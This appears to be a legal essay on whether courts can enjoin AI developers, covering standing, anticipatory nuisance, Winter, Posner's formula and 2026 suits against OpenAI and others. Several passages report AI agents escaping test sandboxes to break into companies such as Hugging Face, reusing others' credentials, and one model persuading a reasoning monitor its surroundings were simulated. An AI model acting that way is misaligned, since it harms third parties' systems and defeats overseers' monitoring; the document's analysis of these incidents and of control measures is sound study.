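In *O'Shea v. Littleton* (1974), 19 residents of Cairo, Illinois, 17 of them black, accused a magistrate and a judge of setting illegal bonds and sentencing black defendants more harshly. They sought an injunction to stop these practices. Justice Byron White wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that past exposure to illegal conduct does not justify an injunction unless it has continuing effects. The residents would face the same judges again only if prosecutors charged them with new crimes, and the Court assumed they would obey the law. White added, however, that past wrongs are evidence of whether a threat is real.

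Justice White applied the rule more harshly in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983). Adolph Lyons alleged that police officers had stopped him for a traffic violation and choked him unconscious although he offered no resistance, damaging his larynx. He sought damages and an order restricting chokeholds, which he linked to many deaths. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that he could not seek the order, though he presumably had standing to claim damages. White reasoned that to seek the order, Lyons would have to show both that he would meet the police again and that either officers choked everyone they met or the city had told them to do so.

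Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that nobody could meet this standard, not even a man the police had nearly choked to death, and that the city could keep its policy as long as it was willing to pay the victims.

### Whether the same company is likely to suffer again

A breached company has one advantage over Lyons and the residents of Cairo, because it is at risk again just by staying online, without breaking the law or even meeting anyone. But it must still show that it is a likely victim of the next escape, and the companies hacked in 2026 differ a good deal in how well they can show this.

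Hugging Face has the best case because the agents attacked it after guessing that it might host answers to their tests, and it is likely to keep hosting such material. OpenAI's agents had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials twice in May, though OpenAI has no evidence that the second episode was connected to the July attack. In *Lyons*, by contrast, the Court noted that Lyons had reported no further trouble with the police in the five months before he sued.

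The victims of Anthropic's models would find it harder to show that another attack is likely. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs because the company shared its name with the test's fictional target, and Anthropic can remove that threat by changing the name. The internal research model found its victim after scanning about 9,000 targets, so that victim has little more reason to expect another attack than thousands of others do. The security company falls somewhere in between, because its scanner routinely installs newly published software and could pick up another malicious package.

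The overall frequency of break-ins is also little help in predicting who the victims would be. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, another 100,000 runs would produce about four more.

In August the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Later disclosures weaken that claim, but a judge would be considering one plaintiff and one developer, and Anthropic's mistakes are weak evidence that OpenAI will make another. OpenAI's own record is more useful to Hugging Face, particularly the September lapse, which happened after OpenAI had added new controls.

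In response, the developers can cite what they have fixed. By 25 July, four days after announcing its role, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model that led the attack. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or reinforcement learning. After a severe alert, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes software that blocks an escape attempt before it takes effect. Anthropic has also asked outside testers to check before every test that the sandbox is sealed.

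These measures are substantial but may not be enough. When Anthropic recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still misbehaved about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic found that its live blocking would reliably catch such behavior, but that another monitor, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the original incident because it accepted Mythos 5's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

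If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI in late July, it could probably have shown a substantial risk of another intrusion. Its case would get weaker with every month that the new controls held. Suing early would also have required OpenAI, under *Laidlaw*, to show that its repairs would last. A company that sues after the repairs must itself prove, under *Lyons*, that they are likely to fail.

### Containing the tests or stopping the release

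A court persuaded of that risk could order OpenAI not to run hacking tests with reduced safeguards unless it had sealed the sandbox and an independent expert had checked it. The court could also require live monitoring and prompt notice to anyone whose systems a model entered. Notice would matter a great deal to the victims. The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents dates from April, but Anthropic did not tell the affected organizations until 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic missed the January incident in its first review.

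The order should also cover training, because OpenAI's agents first found unauthorized routes to the internet during training runs in May. Complying would take little extra work, since both developers say they already do most of what the order would require. The order is still necessary, though they would argue otherwise, because a company can quietly relax its own policy when a deadline approaches but can be held in contempt for breaking a court order.

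A ban on release would be much harder to justify. It would not have protected Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. Under *Cuno*, a plaintiff needs standing for each kind of relief, and an injury from a badly contained test does not show that the public product will injure the same company. OpenAI found in one evaluation of this kind that a model's rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A plaintiff would need evidence to answer that figure, even though it is the company's own and covers only one evaluation. Even LASST, which wants safer AI generally, asks in this suit for an order against unauthorized access to other people's computers.

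A ban on training is more closely connected to the harm. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing its systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. But a general ban would stop much harmless work, and a judge would want to know why containment was not enough. If OpenAI's models kept escaping despite a containment order, the plaintiff would have a much stronger argument for pausing that kind of training.

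The argument against a release ban is weakest when the developer plans to publish the model's weights. The developer could not rely on the safeguards in its hosted product, because people who downloaded the model could remove them and run it much as the testers had. A break-in during testing would then be good evidence of what the released model could do. In July, OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face as a target themselves, which weakens the developer's likely reply that somebody would still have to choose it.

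## What a court must find before it stops a threatened harm

The Fresno resident, unlike a company that a model has already hacked, has no past injury to base her case on, so she must ask a judge for an order to prevent a harm that may never come. Courts have granted such orders for centuries, but they disagree about how likely the harm must be and whether a more severe harm can justify an order at a lower probability.

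### Restraining a wrong before it happens

English lawyers call this kind of suit a *quia timet* action, from the Latin for "because he fears". The plaintiff in *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885) owned a paper mill that relied on clean water from the River Irwell. An alkali manufacturer leased land a mile and a half upstream and began piling chemical waste on it at 1,000 tons a month. The mill owner feared the heap would eventually leak into the river and make the water useless for fine paper.

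Mr Justice Pearson dismissed the suit but left the mill owner free to sue again if the danger became imminent. He reasoned that the heap might not leak for years, that the manufacturer could keep the liquid out of the river with care, and that someone might find a way to make the liquid harmless before then. A developer could make a similar argument about safeguards it is still improving.

English judges still cite Pearson's rule in *Fletcher v. Bealey* that a plaintiff who has not yet been hurt must prove "imminent danger" and show that the damage, if it comes, will be very substantial. Pearson came close to requiring that the damage be irreparable. Unless the danger was so close that nobody could doubt it, he wanted proof that the plaintiff would be unable to protect himself later if the court refused to act now. The mill owner in that case could watch the heap and return to court when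 it started to leak. Someone who fears an open-weight release could not do the same, so she easily meets this part of the test, though she still has to prove that the danger is imminent.

In *Graigola Merthyr Co Ltd v Swansea Corporation* (1928), a dispute about refilling a reservoir, Lord Hanworth defended early action with Edward Coke's maxim, "preventing justice excelleth punishing justice." But he too expected evidence that the injury would happen if the court did not intervene.

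In the United States, the usual claim is anticipatory nuisance, which aims to stop an activity before it becomes a nuisance. The Illinois Appellate Court describes a 2003 case in which a trial judge temporarily blocked a proposed hog farm because there was a "high probability" that it would harm its neighbors' health and welfare. The state had already granted the owners a permit to build. The resident wants this kind of order, but a judge can learn what a hog farm does to its neighbors by looking at existing ones. Earlier models are a less reliable guide to a frontier model, because it is supposed to do things they could not.

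### The landfill at Wilsonville

The leading American case is *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). In 1977 a company opened a hazardous-waste landfill on 130 acres in and beside a small Illinois village. It buried cyanide, arsenic, pesticides and PCBs (toxic industrial chemicals), mostly in steel drums, in trenches above an abandoned coal mine. The state had licensed the site and approved 185 permits for the waste. The village sued within months, and the county and the state's attorney general also brought claims. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered the company to close the landfill, dig up all the waste and restore the land.

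The company appealed, and the Illinois Supreme Court had to decide whether the evidence of future harm was good enough. The soil was supposed to hold the waste in place, but tests by the company's own experts after the site opened showed that it was between nine and 700 times as permeable as the state's suggested limit. There was also evidence that the ground above the old mine was sinking. Nolan Augenbaugh, who chaired a university mining department, found cracks in a wheat field about half a mile from the site. He had a trench dug across them and poured dye into a crack ten feet from the trench, and the dye reached it within 25 minutes. He expected similar cracks at the landfill to carry chemicals into the groundwater. Two scientists also testified that the buried chemicals might react with one another and cause fires, explosions or poisonous gas.

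The company's experts replied that any sinking would be shallow and that engineers could repair it. One said the site confined the chemicals so completely that a reaction was impossible. The trial judge believed the village's witnesses.

The company argued that a court must find a "dangerous probability" of harm before it can stop a prospective nuisance. The Illinois Supreme Court agreed, added that the harm must be "highly probable", and held that the village had met the standard. The court gave the state's permits no weight because officials had relied on data from the company that turned out to be wrong. A plaintiff could make the same argument about a government test of an AI model if the testers had relied on inaccurate information from the developer.

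The case is less helpful to the resident partly because the landfill was already causing trouble. The company did not dispute that its spills, dust and smells were disturbing the village, so the judges could say that the nuisance already existed and that only the worst damage lay in the future. A court could not say the same of an unreleased model that has never escaped from a test.

The evidence was also less certain than "highly probable" suggests. The scientists admitted that a chemical reaction was not certain and called an explosion "entirely possible". In its main sentence on the point, the court wrote that the site would very probably be a nuisance *if* the chemicals escaped, which hardly anyone would deny. It then relied on expert testimony that the chemicals would escape. The court might well have demanded stronger proof if the landfill had threatened the village with bad smells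 rather than cancer and birth defects.

### Whether a graver harm can be less likely

Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result in *Wilsonville* but wanted the court to be open about this. He thought the "highly probable" standard was too rigid and that the more severe the possible harm, the lower the probability a court should require. Otherwise, he warned, an extremely dangerous operation could continue until it had brought a whole community "to the brink of certain disaster."

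In the earlier invented example, a dangerous and badly protected model had a 5 percent chance of contributing to mass harm within a year of release. A judge would have to allow the release under the majority's standard but could stop it under Ryan's, though Ryan did not explain how low a probability would be enough. Smith (2005), in *Re-Validating The Doctrine of Anticipatory Nuisance*, also argues that courts should weigh the probability of an injury together with its size, but wants legislatures to specify what evidence a plaintiff must produce.

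Who is suing also matters. The village and the attorney general could ask the court to consider the danger to everyone. A private person who sues over a public nuisance usually has to show an injury different in kind from the public's. *A Dozen Landmark Nuisance Cases* (2020) describes how the Hopi Tribe lost on this ground in 2018 after suing over a ski resort's use of treated wastewater to make snow on a mountain the tribe holds sacred. The resident would face the same objection, so the city would be a better plaintiff.

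A federal appeals court came close to Ryan's approach six years before *Wilsonville*. Reserve Mining, an iron-ore company, was dumping about 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior. The waste contained fibers resembling asbestos, and some of them reached the drinking water of Duluth, Minnesota. Doctors knew that breathing asbestos could cause cancer but did not know whether drinking it could. In 1974 Judge Miles Lord ordered the plant to stop at once, but the appeals court suspended his order within days.

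In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), the Eighth Circuit found that nobody could show that fibers from the waste a company was dumping into the water would probably make people ill. It still required the company to stop, because the evidence supported a reasonable medical concern and the federal water pollution law covered discharges "endangering" public health. The judges read that word as a precautionary term that covered potential as well as proven harm. But they let the plant stay open while the company arranged to put the waste on land, and the dumping continued until 1980. Closing the plant would certainly have put more than 3,000 people out of work, while the danger to health was impossible to predict.

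*Reserve Mining* is encouraging for plaintiffs because the court acted on a danger whose probability it could not estimate. However, the judges relied on the wording of a federal statute, and no federal statute prohibits releasing a model that endangers public health. Their compromise would also be much less useful against an irreversible release. Stopping the dumping was still worthwhile after five more years, but strangers could download a model's weights within five minutes.

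Courts can refuse to stop an activity even after it has done proven damage. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), dust and blasting from a New York cement plant had seriously harmed its neighbors' property. *A Dozen Landmark Nuisance Cases* explains that the state's highest court declined to close the plant, which had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, and instead made the company pay permanent damages. A dissenting judge objected that the court was "licensing a continuing wrong" and would have given the company 18 months to fix the problem before an injunction took effect. Damages gave those neighbors some compensation, but they would be a poor substitute for an injunction if the harm might kill the plaintiff or bankrupt the defendant.

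### Likely harm under Winter

In federal court, the resident would have to meet the standard set in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). The Navy was using powerful sonar in submarine-hunting exercises off southern California. The Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the sonar injured whales and other marine mammals, and that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental study. A judge let the exercises continue under several restrictions, including one that made the Navy switch off the sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Ninth Circuit upheld the restrictions, reasoning that a plaintiff with a strong legal case needs to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm.

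Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court, called that standard too lenient. He wrote that a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show that she will probably win the case, that she will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors her, and that the order would serve the public interest. The Court lifted the two restrictions the Navy had challenged because it thought the need for realistic training clearly outweighed any injury to the animals.

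In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that courts had traditionally used a sliding scale, sometimes accepting a lower likelihood of harm from a plaintiff with a very strong case. She did not think the majority had ended that practice. The Ninth Circuit still uses a sliding scale for the strength of the plaintiff's case. Under *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), a plaintiff whose case raises serious questions can get an injunction without showing that she will probably win, if the hardships tip sharply in her favor. But she must still show that irreparable harm is likely.

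The Supreme Court has never said what probability counts as "likely". A 5 percent chance of mass harm would almost certainly not qualify, however many people it might kill. The resident could instead argue that a developer about to publish a model's weights is certain to expose her to a permanent danger, and that this exposure is itself an irreparable harm. The argument has some merit, but a judge would probably object that any risk would count as a certain harm if plaintiffs only had to prove that they will be exposed to it.

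### Posner's formula

A formula from the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986) gives more weight to the size of the harm. A small manufacturer of surgical staplers had tried to drop its American distributor, and a judge ordered it to honor the contract until trial. Judge Richard Posner, who was known for applying economics to law, upheld the order. He pointed out that a judge who rules before trial has incomplete evidence and will sometimes make a mistake, either by refusing an order that the plaintiff deserves or by granting one that she does not. The judge should choose whichever course has the lower expected cost of error, which means granting the order only if

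P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the chance the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm she will suffer if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm the defendant will suffer if the judge grants it. The judge can also include harm to other people in either Hp or Hd.

Suppose a judge thinks the resident has a 30 percent chance of winning at trial. The release has a 0.001 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, mostly to other people, and an order keeping the model off the market until trial would cost the developer $4 billion. Posner did not discuss how to treat a harm that may never happen, but the natural method is to multiply the loss by its probability, which makes Hp $10 billion. The expected cost of wrongly refusing the order is then 0.3 × $10 billion, or $3.0 billion, and the expected cost of wrongly granting it is 0.7 × $4 billion, or $2.8 billion, so the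 judge should grant the order.

A judge who applied *Winter* would deny a preliminary injunction, because a plaintiff with a 30 percent chance of winning is not likely to succeed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster does not make harm likely.

The formula's answer is fragile, as the following changes to the invented figures show.

| Change to the example | Cost of wrongly refusing | Cost of wrongly granting | Decision |
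|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0 billion | $2.8 billion | Grant |
| Chance of disaster is 0.0009 | $2.7 billion | $2.8 billion | Refuse |
| Chance of disaster is 0.0001 | $0.3 billion | $2.8 billion | Refuse |
| Chance of disaster is 0.01 | $30 billion | $2.8 billion | Grant |
| A rival's similar model makes the order half as effective | $1.5 billion | $2.8 billion | Refuse |
| Delay also costs the model's users $1 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.5 billion | Refuse |

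Nobody can measure the risk from an unreleased model precisely enough to tell a chance of 0.001 from one of 0.0009. Experts might reasonably disagree about whether the chance is one in 100 or one in 10,000. The cost of wrongly refusing an injunction is $30 billion at the first figure and $0.3 billion at the second.

A plaintiff could also win by imagining a bigger disaster. If a judge valued the Earth at $10,000 trillion and gave Walter Wagner's theory about the Large Hadron Collider a one in a million chance of being right, Hp would again be $10 billion. Plaintiffs could challenge almost any machine this way. *Winter* prevents this by requiring them to show that the harm is likely, however large it would be.

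Another weakness of the example is its P of 0.3, which makes sense only if the resident can win without proving that disaster is likely, for instance because the developer skipped a test that a statute required. If she sued for anticipatory nuisance in a state that follows the *Wilsonville* majority, she would have to prove at trial that the harm was highly probable. If she admits there that the chance of harm is one in 1,000, she will almost certainly lose, so P is close to zero and the judge should refuse the order.

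Posner wrote that he was not offering a new legal standard and did not want to force judges into a "quantitative straitjacket." His colleague Luther Swygert dissented, partly because he thought the formula would not help trial judges. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* (1987), by law professor Linda Mullenix, called Posner's efforts to quantify procedure "an abomination in theory and practice."

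That seems too harsh, because the formula reveals a real fault in *Winter*. A judge who follows *Winter* must refuse to block an act with a well-documented 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but may block one with a 60 percent chance of causing a much smaller loss. Courts would do better to answer claims like Wagner's by demanding good evidence that the danger exists, as the Eighth Circuit did when it asked for a reasonable medical concern. But *Winter* binds every lower federal court, and the Supreme Court applied the *Winter* test again in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024).

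### Writing an order that a developer can follow

A judge who wants to help the resident must still specify what the developer may not do. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without just referring to the complaint. A company that disobeys can face heavy fines for contempt, so it needs to know in advance what would violate the order.

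Music publishers who sued Anthropic for training Claude on their song lyrics asked Judge Eumi Lee to bar the company from training on them while the case continued. According to TechTarget's *Anthropic's early lawsuit win pushes courts forward on fair use*, she refused on 25 March 2025, partly because the details of the proposed order were "elusive and poorly defined." The publishers had listed 500 songs but called the list "illustrative and non-exhaustive", so Anthropic could not have known which other lyrics to avoid. It was also unclear whether the company would have to retrain existing models. Lee worried that retraining them, or rebuilding the data for models still in development, could impose unforeseeable costs. She also found that the publishers had not shown irreparable harm.

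The publishers had already obtained a narrower commitment in January 2025, when Anthropic agreed to keep the filters that prevent Claude from reproducing their lyrics. That commitment was clear, and the publishers could check it by prompting Claude.

An order to stop developing "dangerous AI" would be much vaguer than the one Lee rejected. The developer could not tell whether it covered a small experiment, a security update or a new version of an old model. The resident should identify the model by its training run as well as its internal name, since a developer can easily change the name. She could then ask the court to bar access by anyone outside the company until a named laboratory has completed a named test. An order against future models would need a measurable boundary, such as the 10^26 computing operations in the state laws, though a capable model might fall below it.

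### Who pays if the order was wrong

Rule 65 also requires plaintiffs other than the federal government to provide security, usually a bond, to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be a mistake. Security can lower Hd in Posner's calculation, because Hd includes only losses that the defendant cannot recover. If the resident could post a $4 billion bond, the developer would recover its losses from a wrongful injunction, and most of the case for refusing the order would disappear.

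The plaintiff cannot post a $4 billion bond. Even if a bonding company charged only 1 percent a year, she would owe $40 million each year, and the company would also want collateral. A judge who insisted on full security would in effect be refusing the order.

Federal judges have discretion over the amount of the bond, and they often require little or nothing from people and groups who sue in the public interest. This helps the resident but leaves the developer to bear the loss, because the Supreme Court said in *W.R. Grace v. Local Union 759* (1983) that a party harmed by a wrongful injunction cannot recover damages if there was no bond. A judge might therefore hesitate to waive the bond when $4 billion is at stake. California also requires a bond for a preliminary injunction but exempts the state and other public bodies, which is another reason the attorney general would be a better plaintiff.

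### How far the order reaches

A court with personal jurisdiction over a developer can control its conduct anywhere in the world. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Steele v. Bulova Watch* (1952), when it let a federal court in Texas stop an American from putting a false Bulova mark on watches in Mexico City. A court in California could therefore stop a San Francisco company from releasing a model in London.

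The order would bind only the developer, its staff and agents, and people who knowingly help it disobey. The court could not bind a foreign developer with no business in the United States.

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a dispute about the President's order restricting birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court said that federal judges probably cannot issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. A developer would argue that one Fresno resident does not need a worldwide ban. But Justice Barrett's opinion included an example that would help the resident. If someone sues a neighbor over loud music, the judge has to order the neighbor to turn it down, even though everyone else on the street also benefits. Similarly, making the model unavailable only in Fresno would not protect the resident, because an attack on the city's water could come from anywhere. If the model's weights were open, a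 local ban would do nothing, since anyone could send the attackers a copy.

### If weights or outputs are speech

A developer would also argue that an order against release violates the First Amendment. Courts call an order that forbids speech in advance a prior restraint, and they nearly always refuse to grant one. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treat those words as the test for such an injunction, which is much harder to meet than the *Winter* test. They found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one. The judge in the *Progressive* case could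 rely on a statute, and the case involved a weapon that everybody knew worked.

The test applies only if the order restrains speech. Mark and Scher doubt that model weights are speech, because weights instruct a machine and people do not use them to explain ideas to one another. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that computers read. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit treated a mathematician's human-readable encryption code as speech but did not extend its ruling to object code. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding.

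A model's outputs are harder to exclude from speech protection. Mark and Scher think that someone who uses a chatbot to write an essay is probably speaking through it, much as she would through any other tool. The developer could therefore argue that blocking the release would silence the model's future users. Judges may not accept this. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway in Florida was not prepared to hold, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot's output was speech.

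The resident's best reply would be that she objects to what the model can do to a computer, regardless of what its users want to say. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), the Supreme Court reviewed an injunction that kept protesters away from the entrance to an abortion clinic. The trial judge had issued it because the protesters had blocked access, not because of their message. The Court therefore applied a more lenient test, under which the order could restrict no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. An injunction that delayed a model's release until the developer had curbed its ability to attack water systems might pass that test. One that stopped the model from discussing certain subjects would be much more vulnerable.

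### The narrow order in Doe v. OpenAI

The plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI* avoided most of these difficulties by asking for very little. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) sets out her allegations. After months of talking to ChatGPT, her former boyfriend became convinced that he had cured sleep apnea. He used ChatGPT to encode a death threat and to produce dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. OpenAI's safety system banned his account in August 2025 for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons." The company upheld the ban on appeal, then lifted it the next day. In November it called her complaint "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more.

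Police arrested the man in January 2026, and a court found him unfit to stand trial. On 8 April a judge ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility. Doe sued in San Francisco the next day, and on 10 April she applied for a restraining order, with a hearing set for 13 April. She wanted OpenAI to cut off his access, check that he had not opened new accounts and tell her if he tried to return. She also wanted it to warn the police and other possible victims if he seemed dangerous, and to give her his complete chat logs.

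OpenAI agreed to suspend the ex-partner's account and take some steps against new ones. It rejected Doe's other emergency requests, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*. Her full lawsuit asks for much more, including an order to stop ChatGPT from offering therapy, but she left those demands out of the emergency application.

Because Doe sued in state court, *Winter* does not apply. California judges consider how likely the plaintiff is to win, and they compare the harm she would suffer without an order with the harm the defendant would suffer under one. A stronger showing on one of these can make up for a weaker showing on the other, as Edelson PC explains. The plaintiff must still have some chance of winning, and California courts have said that fear of future harm is not enough. But this test is closer to Posner's formula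 than to *Winter*, which helps Doe. She says in her application that complying would cost OpenAI nothing. Even if it cost $10,000 and she had only a 30 percent chance of winning, the formula would support an order once the harm to her exceeded about $23,000. A credible threat to her life easily exceeds that. On the earlier figures, the resident would have to show an expected harm of more than $9.3 billion.

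Doe could also name the man she feared and prove what he had already done. She asked the judge to waive the bond, which is easier to justify when the defendant has almost nothing to lose. Her request for the chat logs is harder to justify, because the man is not a party to the suit and has his own interest in keeping his conversations private. Her request for warnings is rather vague, since it would apply if OpenAI had "any reason to believe" he was a threat.

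The resident could copy this approach if the developer planned a hosted release. She could ask that the developer give Fresno's water utility access to the model 30 days before launch, instead of asking a judge to stop the launch, so that the utility could find and fix weaknesses in its systems. The developer could also agree to block requests that name those systems and to report anyone who makes them. Such an order would be easy to write and inexpensive to follow, though an attacker could hide his target. Blocking and reporting would not work if the developer planned to publish the weights, but the 30 days would still be useful. She could ask the judge to delay publication for only that long, which would cost the developer far less than an injunction lasting until trial.

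## The 2026 state-court suits to halt model development

Florida and the four nonprofits that want to halt the development of frontier models sued in state court, as Jane Doe did. They therefore avoid the Article III rules under which Tamlyn Hunt lost in Hawaii, though states have their own timing rules.

In *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court said that Article III does not bind state courts, even when they interpret federal law. Taxpayers and a teachers' association had persuaded Arizona's highest court to strike down a state law on mineral leases, which they said earned too little for the schools. Mining companies asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the Court's opinion, doubted that the taxpayers and teachers could have sued in federal court, but the Court held that the companies could seek review because the judgment had injured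 them. Similarly, a developer that lost in San Francisco could ask the Supreme Court to consider a First Amendment defense, even if the nonprofits could not have sued in federal court.

How much this helps a plaintiff depends on the state. In *Department of Revenue v. Kuhnlein* (1994), Florida's Supreme Court let drivers challenge a $295 fee on cars from other states, over the state's objection that they had not paid it or asked for a refund. The court wrote that standing exists in Florida, "but not in the rigid sense employed in the federal system." California is closer to the federal courts on ripeness. In *Pacific Legal Foundation v. California Coastal Commission* (1982), its Supreme Court borrowed the fitness and hardship test from *Abbott*. It refused to hear a challenge to guidelines on public access to beaches because the commission would apply them one permit at a time and nobody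 could yet say how.

An attorney general also has the advantage of not needing an injury of his own to sue, because he enforces the state's statutes much as a prosecutor does.

The consumer laws of both states also cover conduct that has not happened yet. Under section 17203 of California's Business and Professions Code, a court may stop anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. The California Attorney General invoked the same words against a carmaker in *People v. Hyundai*. Section 501.207 of the Florida Statutes lets the attorney general seek an order against anyone who is "likely to violate" the law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. It also lets a judge reasonably restrict a defendant's future activities.

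This wording makes timing less of a problem. Anthropic plans to start pre-training its next model in January, so a California judge could find in December that the company "proposes" to do so, even though the model does not exist yet and nobody can say whom it might hurt. But the judge would still have to find the training unlawful, and neither statute mentions AI.

| | Florida | Eight other states | Four nonprofits |
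|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in 2026 | 1 June, with a motion on 28 September | Mid-October | 12 November |
| Defendants | OpenAI and Sam Altman | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division |
| Harm alleged so far | Violence, self-harm, misleading advertising | Violence, self-harm, concealed risks | Break-ins and other unauthorized acts by AI agents |
| Order sought on future models | No new models without safeguards approved by a third party | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned | Nothing more capable than the developers' best systems at filing |

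### Florida's suit and its September motion

Florida was the first state to bring a civil suit against OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. Attorney General James Uthmeier's complaint accuses the company of violating consumer law and creating a public nuisance, alleging that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, caused addiction in children and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. The privacy group EPIC's summary, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), also lists dangerous medical advice among the alleged harms.

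Much of Uthmeier's evidence concerns advertising. OpenAI advertised that ChatGPT could help run a 2,000-acre farm, and Altman described one version as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket." Uthmeier contrasts these claims with a study that found errors in about 45 percent of AI chatbots' answers about world events. He also wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that Altman chose which features to release.

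Hunt could only say what AI might do to Hawaii, but Florida is suing over a product with millions of users in the state, including, by its own count, tens of thousands of children under 13. A judge can decide whether the advertising was deceptive without predicting anything about future models, so this part of the case is ripe.

Uthmeier's motion of 28 September does require a prediction. He argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) lists the terms he wants the judge to impose while the case continues. OpenAI would have to keep minors off ChatGPT, stop advertising it as "safe, accurate, or reliable", and stop giving it human traits. ChatGPT would also have to stop offering more information after answering a question, a practice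 Florida considers a way of keeping people hooked. OpenAI could not develop new models until a third party had approved safeguards for training and against automated cyberattacks, but existing models could stay in use.

Press accounts differ on the scope of the last term. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* and Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026) describe a ban on developing new models. La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*, citing Bloomberg Law, describes a requirement for approval before release. The Blaze writes that OpenAI could not release future models in Florida if it failed to comply.

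The June complaint seeks to stop practices "in the State of Florida", but OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. So a Florida judge could more easily justify controlling what the company sells to Floridians than what it trains elsewhere. But keeping a model out of Florida would not protect the state from a cyberattack launched with it somewhere else.

The terms on minors, advertising, human traits and follow-up offers match the harms in the complaint fairly well, but the ban on new models does not. A teenager who got instructions for self-harm got them from a model that Florida would leave on the market, and the next model might refuse to give them. Florida could reply that the problem persists from one model to the next. ChatGPT has run on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and several versions of GPT-5, and if the state can prove that each gave children dangerous advice, a judge could reasonably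 conclude that the next one will too. That might justify making OpenAI test a new model on conversations with distressed teenagers before offering it in Florida, but it would not justify stopping all development.

Florida relies on other evidence for the cyberattack safeguards. La Nación reports that the motion cites the Hugging Face attack and an incident involving an Australian government health system. The Hugging Face attack happened about six weeks after Florida filed its complaint, so OpenAI could object that the motion goes beyond the case the state brought. Uthmeier could ask to amend the complaint, but he would still have to connect those break-ins to consumers or the public in Florida.

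The motion could still succeed, because Florida's courts have generally excused the state from proving irreparable harm when a statute authorizes the injunction. The motion was pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI publicly pointed to its pause in training and called for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company."

OpenAI has also denied that ChatGPT was responsible for a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which Florida's attorney general has linked to the case. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss separate suits by survivors and victims' families, arguing that the law does not recognize such claims. That defense may be less effective against the state, which could win under the consumer law by proving that OpenAI's advertising was likely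 to mislead people, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to the shooting.

### The eight states' suits

In mid-October, eight other state attorneys general filed coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of concealing ChatGPT's risks to public safety (Nagle, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT’s Safety*). Hindustan Times reports that they allege ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models, which help build more capable versions of themselves, unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment after the filing.

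The claims for penalties are ripe because they concern conversations that have already happened. But the order about self-improving models has little to do with those conversations, because a chatbot can give a teenager terrible advice without being able to do research, and a model that runs experiments inside OpenAI may never talk to one.

The states can show what OpenAI intends, since Altman has set March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. Under a statute worded like Florida's, that target might be good evidence of what the company is likely to do. The states would still have to explain why building such a system deceives consumers or treats them unfairly.

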